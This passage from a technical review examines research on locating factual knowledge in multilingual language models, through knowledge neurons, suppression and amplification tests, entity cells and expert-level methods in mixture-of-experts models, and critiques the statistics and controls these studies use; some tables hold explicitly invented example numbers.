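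Most of the relation neurons were in the middle layers, unlike language neurons, which cluster near the input and output. Similar relations shared some of their neurons. For example, the relations for a person's occupation and an athlete's position had 297 neurons in common, although their lists of people had almost no names in common. Since relation neurons often work across languages too, a search for language-independent knowledge neurons can easily pick them up.

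However, different subjects can still have the same answers. One of the relations links landmarks to their continents, and the further landmarks must be on the same few continents as those used to find the neurons. Some of the neurons for this relation may therefore simply promote "Europe" or "Asia".

### Neurons for an answer

Wang and colleagues use an "effective score" to measure how directly a neuron promotes an answer. They multiply the neuron's value vector by its activation and take the dot product with the vector that represents the answer word. For a question about Austria's capital, a high score means that the neuron pushes the output towards "Vienna". The score doesn't show whether the neuron does this only for such questions or whenever Vienna is a plausible answer.

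The same ambiguity affects one of Dai and colleagues' main results. Their knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences containing both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on sentences containing only the subject, with a random word hidden. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever BERT has to fill in "Dublin" would produce the same difference.

Their example sentences about Dublin make a better comparison because the hidden answer is always the same. The two neurons linked to Ireland's capital were far more active when a sentence called Dublin the capital than when it only mentioned the city. These neurons seem to respond to more than the word "Dublin", although the sentences are extreme cases from a small collection.

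### A procedure for one fact

To separate these possibilities for Austria's capital, a researcher can run the attribution method on several other facts and compare the results within each language:

1. Label the language neurons. Use ordinary text and the distribution-aware method, and include neurons shared by several languages.
2. Find the neurons for about 50 other capitals that the model knows, and subtract those that appear for more than 10% of them. Dai and colleagues used the same limit when choosing which neurons to edit. If the comparison prompts are in French, this step also removes neurons that promote French words on every prompt, including many that step 1 missed.
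3. Compare facts with the same answer. Franz Schubert was born in Vienna, so a neuron that also scores high for his birthplace probably promotes the city's name. The form of the answer has to match. Finnish would normally use "Wienissä" ("in Vienna") after "was born", so the prompt should be "Franz Schubertin syntymäkaupunki oli" ("Franz Schubert's city of birth was"), which leads to "Wien".
4. Compare facts with the same subject, such as Austria's official language. A neuron that scores high for both facts may respond to Austria in general.

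The table gives invented scores for four neurons that passed in all three languages, averaged over the languages.

| Neuron | Capital of Austria | Capital of Hungary | Schubert's birthplace | Language of Austria | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Capitals |
| X | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 | The word for Vienna |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 | Austria |
| Z | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Perhaps this fact |

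Simple set subtraction would treat all four as language-independent knowledge neurons, but only Z is good evidence that the languages share this fact. W shows that they share a way of handling capitals, and Y that they share a representation of Austria, but both neurons would also be there if each language stored the link between Austria and Vienna separately. X needs a closer look because the city has a different name in each language. A neuron that promotes all three names probably represents the city itself or some feature the names share, such as the letters "Vi" or "Wi".

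Often nothing like Z will remain. The model could still know the fact and share it across languages. It could produce "Vienna" by combining neurons for Austria with neurons for capitals, without any single neuron being specific to the fact. The link could also be in the attention layers, which these methods don't score.

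## Testing the neurons by switching them off and amplifying them

Researchers usually test a fact's knowledge neurons by changing the neurons' activations while the model answers a prompt. Suppression sets the activations to zero, and amplification doubles them. If the neurons contribute to an answer such as "Vienna", suppression should make that answer less likely and amplification should make it more likely. Neither operation changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only for that prompt.

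### The original results in BERT

In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31.17%. These are large effects for about four neurons out of 36,864. The comparison method picked neurons by activation alone, and those neurons had little effect. Suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.47%, and amplifying them lowered it by 1.27%. For one relation, a product's developer, suppressing them raised the probability.

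This comparison is fairly demanding. The highly active neurons had an average activation above 2.2 even on random text, while the knowledge neurons averaged only 0.485 on text that contained their fact. Doubling an activation of 2.2 usually changes the model much more than doubling one of 0.485, yet it affected the answer much less.

The percentages are relative changes in the probability of the correct answer, which makes them easy to misread. A 29% fall takes a probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which may still leave the correct answer ranked first. A fall from 0.0010 to 0.0007 counts just as much towards the average, although BERT gave the correct answer almost no probability to begin with. Amplification can raise a probability of 0.9 by at most 11%, so the average gain of 31% must come partly from facts whose correct answers started with lower probabilities.

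### What suppression adds to the attribution score

Suppression is not a fully independent check on the search for neurons, because integrated gradients estimates how much probability the answer would lose if a neuron's activation fell to zero, and suppression measures that loss. Switching off the few highest-scoring neurons out of 36,864, on the same prompts used to score them, should therefore lower the answer's probability.

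The test is still worth running, because the estimate can be wrong, as it was in the small replication in *Darkness Visible*. Suppressing several neurons together also shows their combined effect, which their separate scores can't predict exactly.

Amplification tests activations above the actual value, which the search does not cover. How much it can reveal depends on the probability the model already gives the correct answer. The table uses the earlier example neuron with P(x) = sigmoid(4x − 2), whose activation was 0.5 on the Finnish prompt and 2 on the English one.

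| Prompt | Normal probability | Suppressed | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.500 | 0.119 (−76%) | 0.881 (+76%) |
| English | 0.998 | 0.119 (−88%) | 1.000 (+0.2%) |

The neuron works the same way in both languages, but amplification seems to help only Finnish. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that the neuron is specific to Finnish.

Suppression is a stronger test when the prompts differ from those used to find the neurons. If the search used only English prompts, the method doesn't guarantee that suppressing the neurons will affect the French answer, "Vienne". A drop in that answer's probability would therefore be evidence that the model uses the same neurons in French. Testing with English paraphrases that weren't used in the search also provides stronger evidence, but to a lesser extent.

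### AMIG's success rate

Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that would also penalise damage to other facts. For each query, they pick a random fact of a different type as the unrelated fact, and calculate

success rate = (average change for the tested facts) / (average change for the unrelated facts)

They calculate this ratio once for suppression and once for amplification, then add the two. Neurons that affect tested and unrelated facts equally would therefore score 1 + 1 = 2. The table gives the results for AMIG and for Dai and colleagues' method, followed by three tests of neurons across languages.

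| Facts and model | AMIG | Dai's method | Shared neurons only | Other language's neurons | Both languages' neurons in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, mBERT | 4.035 | 3.944 | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English, mGPT | 5.603 | 5.207 | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |
| Chinese, mBERT | 10.285 | 5.579 | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese, mGPT | 7.859 | 5.439 | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |

In English, AMIG outperforms the older method by only 2% in mBERT and 8% in mGPT, compared with 84% and 44% in Chinese. Chen and colleagues conclude that AMIG locates knowledge neurons more precisely.

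The three columns on the right matter more for the question of shared facts. Neurons found in one language had little selective effect in the other, with scores just above 2. The shared neurons scored much higher in Chinese, and Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that these neurons make cross-lingual editing possible. But in English, the shared neurons scored only 2.359 and 2.542. Averaged over switching off and amplifying, their effect on the tested fact was about 1.2 to 1.3 times their effect on an unrelated one, which is weak support for the idea that they hold the fact for both languages.

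The ratio itself is also unreliable. Suppose one method changes the tested facts by 40% and unrelated facts by 10%, while another changes them by 8% and 1%. The first method gets a ratio of 4 and the second a ratio of 8, although the second has only a fifth of the effect on the tested facts. Chen and colleagues report the ratios without the underlying changes, so the high Chinese scores could mean that the neurons strongly affected the tested facts, or that unrelated Chinese facts barely changed.

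As printed, the formula also averages the changes with their signs, so increases and decreases cancel out. For example, if half the unrelated facts rise by 10% and the other half fall by 8%, the average change is 1%, and a method that changes the tested facts by 20% gets a ratio of 20. Averaging the sizes of the changes would give 9% for the unrelated facts and a ratio of 2.2.

Chen and colleagues excluded extreme cases because even one can distort the average. If 999 facts change by 20% and one rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the average change goes from 20% to 30%. But this rule selects facts by the result of the experiment. The unrelated facts also always have a different relation, so a neuron that helps with every capital city looks highly selective for Austria's. Chen and colleagues didn't include random neurons in the comparison either, so it isn't clear that the chance score is really 2.

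### MATRICE's test in seven languages

Cao and colleagues again used the simpler measure, the relative change in the correct answer's probability. They suppressed and amplified the neurons identified with MATRICE in mBERT, mGPT, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and measured the answers in all seven languages of RML-LAMA. They compared the results with those for neurons identified with AMIG and for the same number of random neurons.

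MATRICE's neurons consistently moved the probability in the expected direction, and generally by more than AMIG's. Part of that advantage may come from MATRICE selecting more neurons, because AMIG's strict intersection leaves few. The random sets are the same size as MATRICE's, but AMIG's are not.

In rare cases, the random neurons had more effect than the neurons chosen by either method. Cao and colleagues suggest that the random sets happened to include very influential neurons, or neurons that are important to one language but left out by both methods. Luck is a plausible explanation only if the sets are large or influential neurons are common. If 100 of Llama 2's 352,256 neurons strongly affected a given answer, a random set of 50 would contain at least one of them about 1.4% of the time.

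If the sets contain thousands of neurons, general damage to the model becomes a more likely explanation for the suppression results. Switching off that many neurons at random can damage the model's output, so the probability of almost any correct answer might fall. The results don't include tests on unrelated facts, which would reveal such damage.

In the ablations, Cao and colleagues removed one part of MATRICE at a time, which weakened both operations by 6% to 18% relative to the full method. They set the full method's effect to 1.000 for every model, so a method that changed the answer's probability by 40% and one that changed it by 4% would both appear as 1.000. The ablations therefore show which parts of MATRICE help, but not how much the neurons matter.

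Cao and colleagues also used amplification to correct wrong answers. They collected prompts in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean that a model had answered incorrectly, and doubled the activations of the neurons for each fact. For the relation "is a member of" in Finnish, this raised Llama 3's accuracy from zero to 45%, while doubling the neurons found by AMIG raised it to 28%. In all four models, the neurons found by either method gave better results than random neurons.

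The result suggests that a model can answer a question wrongly in Finnish even when the fact is available to it. However, finding the neurons requires the correct answer, so amplifying them pushes the model towards an answer the researcher already has. The test also includes only questions the model first got wrong, so accuracy can't go down. And some of the facts are poor tests of recall. In Cao and colleagues' example, amplification makes Llama 3 answer that Istanbul Airport is named after Istanbul, a word already in the question.

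### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Suppression can also miss neurons that contribute to a fact, because other neurons can compensate for their loss. Chen and colleagues call such neurons "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can perform the same function. Each neuron may also have other uses, so deleting it could impair the model's recall of a different fact.

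A set of neurons is degenerate if it meets two conditions:

- switching off any part of the set lowers the answer's probability by no more than a small threshold, T_low
- switching off the whole set lowers it by more than a large threshold, T_high

With n knowledge neurons there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to switch off, so Chen and colleagues search only for pairs. They first switch off each neuron by itself and keep those whose loss makes little difference. Then they switch off every pair of the neurons they kept and record the pairs that cause a large drop. For ten neurons, this takes at most 10 + 45 = 55 tests instead of 1,023.

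They found such pairs in mBERT and mGPT, and also in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2. A model can therefore have backup neurons without storing a fact separately for each language. Some of the pairs in mBERT could still consist of one neuron used mainly for English and another used mainly for Chinese.

The definition has a weakness because it depends on probabilities, which flatten out near 1. The pair of interchangeable neurons from the scoring example, with P = sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂) − 2), shows the problem. The last column gives the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which have no upper limit.

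| Switched off | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 0.998 | 6 |
| One neuron | 0.881 | 2 |
| Both neurons | 0.119 | −2 |

With T_low = 0.2 and T_high = 0.5, this pair counts as degenerate. But neither neuron compensates for the loss of the other, because each adds 4 to the log-odds whether or not the other is on. If they did back each other up, switching off one would have little effect on the log-odds, and then switching off the other would have a much larger one. Reporting log-odds would separate the two cases. This matters when comparing languages, because a model that assigns a very high probability to a fact in English will seem to have more backup neurons there than in Finnish.

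Chen and colleagues also used degenerate neurons to detect false statements, judging a statement true if the neurons were active enough. For Chinese facts in mGPT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.0004 to 0.669. If the test contains one wrong answer for every right one, as their description suggests, 0.669 is barely better than the 0.667 they would get by calling every statement true.

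Their example of degeneracy has a set of two neurons and a set of three, which a search for pairs can't find. In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) remove the limit of one neuron on each side. They group knowledge neurons into clusters and check whether each cluster can sustain the fact without the others. The distance between neurons in neighbouring layers is 1/|w|, where w is the weight of the connection between them. For neurons in layers further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons, and neurons in the same layer have an infinite direct distance. The method raises a distance threshold step by step, joins neurons closer than the threshold, and keeps clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of thresholds. It then drops any cluster that gives the correct answer a probability below 0.3.

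The distance ignores the sign of the connection, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is also not obvious what w should be, since feed-forward neurons in different layers have no direct connection and interact through the model's running vector.

One test switched off the clusters one after another in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The answer's probability typically fell by less than 20% as long as one cluster remained on, and by about 40% to 60% once all of them were off. This sudden drop is better evidence that clusters back each other up than the pairs are, because it also appears in sets of three or more clusters. But a probability that starts close to 1 can fall in the same way even if the clusters don't back each other up.

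Their summary score is harder to interpret. It is the final drop minus the average of the earlier drops, divided by the standard deviation of the earlier drops. If the earlier drops are 5%, 11% and 17% and the last is 40%, the score is 5.9. If the earlier drops are 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% and the last is 4%, the score is 23, even though the neurons hardly matter. When a set has only two clusters, there is no useful standard deviation, so the score is the difference between the two drops. AMIG produces only sets of two clusters, so its average score of 1.68 in GPT-2 isn't comparable with the new method's 26.82, which averages over several set sizes. For sets of two alone, the new method scores 45.10.

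Chen and colleagues repeated the clustering test with French facts in Llama 2 and got an average of 11.38, almost the same as the 11.63 for English. They take this as a sign that the method captures structures that don't depend on language. The result suggests that French facts also have backup neurons, but it doesn't show whether the French and English clusters contain the same neurons. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the model stores one shared fact or two copies.

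### Do the neurons store facts or help express them?

Even a clear effect from suppressing neurons doesn't show whether they store the fact or only help to produce the answer. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines this question by applying Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, where there is no fact to store.

They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which replacing "those" with "that" would be ungrammatical. They searched BERT for the neurons behind the choice of the right determiner, using the same thresholds as in the search for facts. They then took 283 determiner-noun pairs, such as "those horses", from the sentences and placed each pair in 1,000 different contexts. The same neuron was found for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another was found for most of the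 singular pairs and none of the plural ones.

Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which hadn't been used to find the neuron. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" isn't grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is correct, but it appears more often before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar.

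These neurons were in BERT's upper layers, like the ones for facts, and the method localized grammar about as precisely as facts. Suppressing them had little effect on BERT's final choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the sentences before suppression and 94.8% afterwards. In three similar tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits based on knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" and that the rest of the model makes the final decision.

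This doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' figures, since a probability can fall by 29% without changing the answer. But Niu and colleagues' results show that the method finds "knowledge neurons" for almost any word a model can predict, so finding them isn't evidence that they store a fact.

Their argument from the small effect on answers is less convincing. If a fact has backup neurons, switching off two to five neurons shouldn't change the answer very often, even if those neurons store part of the fact. But if defenders of knowledge neurons count large effects as evidence of storage and small effects as evidence of backup, no suppression test could count against their theory. To make the backup explanation testable, a researcher would have to identify the backup neurons first and predict how much the answer will change when all of them are off.

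Chen and colleagues respond only briefly to this and other criticism in their follow-up on degenerate neurons. They accept that the theory has limitations but say the critics acknowledge that it is useful in many cases. That is a generous reading of Niu and colleagues, who call the theory an oversimplification at best.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object more generally to this kind of evidence. Many researchers, including Dai and colleagues, support a claim about where a model stores something by changing that part of the model and observing the expected effect. Hase and colleagues call this reasonable but incomplete. By itself, it doesn't show that the effect grows with the strength of the localisation, that the change has to be made there, or that no other place would work better.

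Switching knowledge neurons off or amplifying them can test two claims. If a higher attribution score means that a neuron matters more to a fact, neurons with higher scores should have larger effects on prompts that the search didn't use. If knowledge neurons are the best place to intervene, other sets of the same size should do worse. Cao and colleagues found that random sets occasionally did better, which suggests that knowledge neurons are not always the best place to intervene.

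Hase and colleagues also found that the results of causal tracing, another way of locating facts, didn't match well with the success of edits to the weights. They suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree about the mismatch but blame the narrow focus on feed-forward layers. They think understanding the whole circuit, including attention, would lead to better control.

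A more direct way to test a search method is to start with a fact whose location is known. Cao and colleagues trained models on new facts while updating only the parameters of chosen neurons. Running the search afterwards would show whether it finds those neurons. A method that finds them could still fail on facts learned in ordinary training.

### Neurons for entities

Some recent evidence suggests that single neurons can be very selective, though for people and places rather than for facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells" in seven models, with the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. After rescaling each activation by the neuron's usual mean and spread on general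 text, they ranked the neurons by

score = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

This favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Dai and colleagues' method would probably miss such neurons, since it scores neurons only at the position of the answer, whereas Yona and colleagues look at the position of the name.

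The test multiplied the activation of each entity's neuron by a factor between 1 and −3. At −3, changing Barack Obama's neuron lowered a measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. Multiplying by zero removes a neuron's contribution, whereas multiplying by −3 reverses that contribution and triples its size, so the result doesn't show that the model needs the neuron to recall the facts.

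Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for all entities, and then activated one entity's cell. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with only 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell or used the average vector alone. All 109 were questions that the model passed when given the real name. They note that choosing the activation strength separately for each entity may make the result look better than it is, but the gap between the right cell and the wrong one is still large.

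The same neuron ranked highest for "Paris" in several languages. If this holds for other names, it would be an early point at which the model's processing of different languages converges, before it has selected a fact. Neuron 18,529 in layer 1 also passed the test for Vienna. Checking whether it responds to "Vienne" and "Wien" would be more informative than the Paris result, because Paris has the same name in many languages.

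Not all the cells are specific to one entity. In the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. In each case the longer name ends with the shorter one, so these cells may respond mainly to the last word. The results were also much weaker in other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 cells passed the first test, but only five could restore facts about their entity. OLMo-7B did best, with 23 out of 37.

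Entity cells therefore support a modest version of the knowledge neuron idea. One neuron can give access to much of the model's information about a person or place, but that information may be spread across many other parts of the model.

### Controls for a multilingual test

A suppression test needs several comparisons to show that a model uses shared neurons to recall Austria's capital in English and French. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the log-odds of each correct answer fall when a researcher switches off different sets of 20 neurons.

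| Neurons switched off | "Vienna" (English) | "Vienne" (French) | "Wien" (Finnish) | "Budapest" (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's capital, found in English | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Austria's capital, found in French | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Hungary's capital, found in English | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Comparison with random neurons suggests that almost all of the 1.8 drop for "Vienne" from switching off the English neurons is a real effect. The neurons for Hungary's capital are a stricter comparison. Switching them off lowers "Vienne" by 0.6 even though they belong to a different fact, so only about 1.2 of the drop is specific to Austria's capital. Switching off the French neurons lowers "Vienne" by 2.6, or 2.0 after subtracting the same 0.6. By the ratio that von Rad and colleagues use, the English neurons have 1.2/2.0 = 60% of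 the effect of the French ones.

The chosen neurons should be compared with many random sets of neurons, because a single set may include an influential neuron by chance. With 1,000 sets, the researcher can report how often a random set has a larger effect than the chosen neurons. Each random set should have the same number of neurons per layer as the chosen set, and similar activations. Many neurons are almost inactive on any given prompt, and changing an activation from 0.01 to zero has almost no effect. Without this matching, the chosen neurons could have a larger effect than the random sets just because they are more active.

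The "Budapest" column shows whether other facts are damaged. A fall of 0.7 there, against 3.0 for "Vienna", means most of the effect is specific to Austria. The researcher should also test facts with other relations and some ordinary text in each language, since a set of neurons that includes French language neurons could lower the scores of all French answers. It also helps to report how often the model's answer changes and whether only its language changes.

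Researchers should use different paraphrases to find the neurons and to test them. With four English wordings, for example, they can find the neurons with two and measure the effect on the other two. If the effect is much smaller on the new wordings than on the first two, the neurons probably depend on the original wording.

Languages can be divided in the same way. MATRICE uses all seven languages to choose its neurons, so an effect in any one of them is partly a result of the selection. It would be much better evidence to leave Finnish out of the search and then test the neurons on "Wien". Repeating this for each language would show whether the result depends on closely related languages such as English and French. If the neurons had no effect in Finnish, the reason could still be that the model knows the fact only weakly in Finnish or that backup neurons compensate.

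## Locating shared knowledge in mixture-of-experts models

The methods so far assume that every neuron in a layer processes every token. That is true of mBERT and Llama 2, but not of mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6, which *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) counts among the leading models. For every token, a router gives each of a layer's small feed-forward networks, or experts, a score, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Its output is

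MoE(h) = Σₑ gₑ × FFNₑ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

where gₑ is the weight that the router gives expert e. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. A neuron with activation a and value vector v now adds gₑav to the running vector, or nothing at all if the router doesn't choose its expert.

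### Why neuron scores are harder to use

The router can make a neuron look language-specific. Suppose an expert contains a neuron for Austria's capital, and the router ranks this expert eighth for the English prompt and ninth for the Finnish one. If the layer runs only the top eight experts, the neuron's Finnish score is zero, even if it would have responded just as strongly to the Finnish prompt. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly leaves out one comparison of activations in mixture-of-experts models because the two prompts in a pair may go to different experts.

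Integrated gradients also has a problem here because it assumes that the answer's probability changes smoothly. Changing an activation in one layer can change which experts a later layer runs, which can make the probability jump. If the probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 and is flat everywhere else, every gradient is zero, so the neuron's score is also zero, even though switching the neuron off would lower the probability by 0.4.

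Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid gradients by adapting Yu and Ananiadou's static method. With u as the running vector before the feed-forward part, the score is

score = log p(answer | u + gₑav) − log p(answer | u)

This covers only a neuron's direct effect on the answer, so it misses neurons that affect the answer through later layers. For each relation, Li and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons and ranked experts by how many of these neurons each contained. Blocking the top ten experts for capitals in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer comes first, 0.5 if it comes second) from 0.71 to 0.40. For birthplaces, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. One expert in layer 20 was among the top five for capitals, birthplaces and official languages, so it probably isn't tied to any single fact.

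Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar score in *Deconstructing Pre-training* to compare the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE with the dense model OLMo. Masking the top 1% of feed-forward neurons lowered performance on a set of relations by 35.5% in OLMoE and 96.2% in OLMo. They conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge more widely. However, OLMoE runs only some of its neurons on any one prompt, so some of the masked neurons may not have been in use. The two models also differ in depth and training text.

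### Comparing right and wrong answers

Bandarkar and colleagues look for whole experts instead of neurons. Their method, XICI, takes advantage of the fact that a model often answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others:

1. Ask the question in every available language. This means 12 languages for ECLeKTic, 31 for MultiLoKo and 42 for a set of prehistory questions from the exam collection Global MMLU.
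2. Divide the languages into those with right answers and those with wrong ones, and drop questions with the same result in every language. This leaves 482 questions for GLM-4.5-Air and 419 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.
3. Record how much weight the router gives each expert, and subtract the expert's average weight in that language.
4. Exclude "generalist" experts, which help with many facts at once. There were between 240 and 316 of them, depending on the model and dataset. Also exclude the first and last five layers in GLM and six in Qwen3.
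5. Test whether each remaining expert gets more weight in the languages with right answers, and keep at most 25 experts per question.

The table shows invented numbers for one expert and one question.

| Language | Answer | Weight on this question | Average weight in this language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | right | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| German | right | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
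| French | right | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Finnish | wrong | 0.050 | 0.055 | −0.005 |
| Korean | wrong | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Thai | wrong | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The expert gets as much weight in Finnish as in English only because the router uses it a lot for Finnish in general. After the subtraction, all three right answers have higher values than all three wrong ones. The Mann–Whitney U test, which Bandarkar and colleagues use, counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher value. Here that is all nine, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The difference between the medians must also meet a threshold, which is 0.01 for GLM. Here the difference is 0.025.

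A one-in-20 chance of perfect separation is weak evidence when there are thousands of experts to test. With 12 languages, six answered correctly and six incorrectly, a given expert has a 1 in 924 probability of separating them perfectly by chance. GLM's layers 6 to 40 contain 4,480 experts, so about five would do so. Bandarkar and colleagues correct for the number of tests. Using more languages also helps, because with 31 languages split 15 to 16, the probability falls to about 1 in 300 million. These figures treat languages as independent, which is too optimistic if, for example, the router handles Spanish and Portuguese almost identically.

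*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for excluding the outer layers. It compared translated sentences in four models and found that routing generally differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The pattern varies between models. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Hebrew and English routing differed most in the deepest layers of every model, but only the Qwen models also showed lower similarity in the earliest layers.

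### What happens when the experts are off

Bandarkar and colleagues test the experts by lowering those experts' router scores to the minimum in the layer and asking the question again in every language. The router then selects other experts in their place, whereas nothing replaces a neuron that is set to zero.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which XICI found experts | 381 | 325 |
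| Average number of experts per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost with the question's own experts off | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost with another question's experts off | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost with random experts off | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions that then fail in every language | 69 | 38 |

Disabling about 20 of GLM's 5,760 experts, chosen for each question, is enough to remove almost half of the right answers. Disabling the experts chosen for a different question does little more damage than disabling random ones, so the chosen experts are rarely ones that the model needs for answering questions in general.

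The comparison with random experts has the same weakness as a comparison with random neurons that are nearly inactive. The router demonstrably uses the experts XICI picks for the question being tested, but it may hardly use the random ones. The other question is also random and may be on an entirely different subject, so experts that handle German television in general would pass the test for a question about a German voice actor.

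XICI also chooses and tests experts on the same answers, so holding back some languages for the test would strengthen the evidence here too.

### Translations or paraphrases

A model can also fail on some wordings of a question in one language, so Bandarkar and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, using the original wording of 250 MultiLoKo questions and ten paraphrases of each written by Gemini 3 Pro. In GLM, switching off the experts found this way removed 34.5% of correct answers, compared with 50.1% for experts found with translations. In Qwen3, the figures were 18.2% and 34.5%.

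GLM's answers varied less between paraphrases than between translations. It answered 70 questions correctly in all 11 wordings but none in all 31 languages, and XICI found experts for only 47 questions with paraphrases, compared with 125 with translations. Part of the advantage of translations could come from having 31 versions rather than 11. The ECLeKTic results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because they reached 43.7% in GLM and 33.2% in Qwen3 with only 12 languages, though on different questions. The number of experts doesn't explain the gap in Qwen3 either, because paraphrases and translations both led to about nine per question.

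### Where the method fails

XICI compares a model's right and wrong answers across languages, so it can't be used for a fact that the model gets right in every language, such as the capital of Austria. Switching off the experts was also much less effective for questions that the model got right in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that such knowledge is more robust, but the test may also be worse at identifying relevant experts in these cases. If a model is right in ten of 12 languages, an irrelevant expert has a 1 in 66 chance of perfectly separating the right answers from the wrong ones, which makes it much harder to distinguish from a relevant expert.

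The experts may also help retrieve a fact without storing it, as Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose GLM answers a question about the voice actor Tobias Meister correctly only in languages with the Latin alphabet. An expert that recognises his name in Latin letters would get more weight in exactly those languages. Subtracting each language's average wouldn't remove this difference, because it depends on his particular name. Switching off the expert could then make the model answer incorrectly even though the fact is stored elsewhere.

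Increasing the experts' router scores in all languages didn't help, so amplification provided no further evidence. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to the experts needing information from earlier layers that is missing when the model fails. If they are right, the experts are necessary but not sufficient.

Changing the router can improve broader skills. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, steering three models towards the middle-layer experts they used for English maths or medicine raised average scores in other languages by 0.7 to 2.6 points. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead trained four models to route translations more like their English originals. Scores were on average 0.9 points higher than after ordinary training on the same text. Neither result shows that changing the router can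 restore a particular missing fact.

Switching experts off also turned 3.9% of GLM's wrong answers into right ones, which is more than the usual 1% to 2% variation between runs. Switching off random experts had about the same effect. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reach an answer through other experts. This redundancy would also make some important experts appear unimportant.

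### Agreement or disagreement between languages

AMIG's intersection selects experts that are used across languages, whereas XICI selects experts whose use differs between the languages in which the model answers correctly and those in which it doesn't. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in eight of 12 languages. An expert used only in those eight would fail a strict intersection but get the best possible result from XICI. An expert used equally in all 12 would pass the intersection but not XICI, because its use is the same for right and wrong answers.

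The intersection therefore suits facts that a model knows in every language, while XICI suits facts that it knows in only some languages. XICI also uses wrong answers well, whereas they can distort AMIG's results.

For 381 of 482 questions, XICI found experts that got more weight across the successful languages as a group. Few such experts would exist if GLM used different experts for the same fact in every language, so this result suggests that these languages share at least part of the process. The 69 questions that failed in every language also suggest sharing. GLM originally answered an average of ten language versions of each question correctly. If it lost each answer independently with a probability of 48%, it would lose all ten only 0.06% of the time, compared with the observed 18%. But the average doesn't show how the correct answers were distributed across questions, and GLM could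 easily lose every answer to a question it got right in only one or two languages.

### Is an expert too large a unit?

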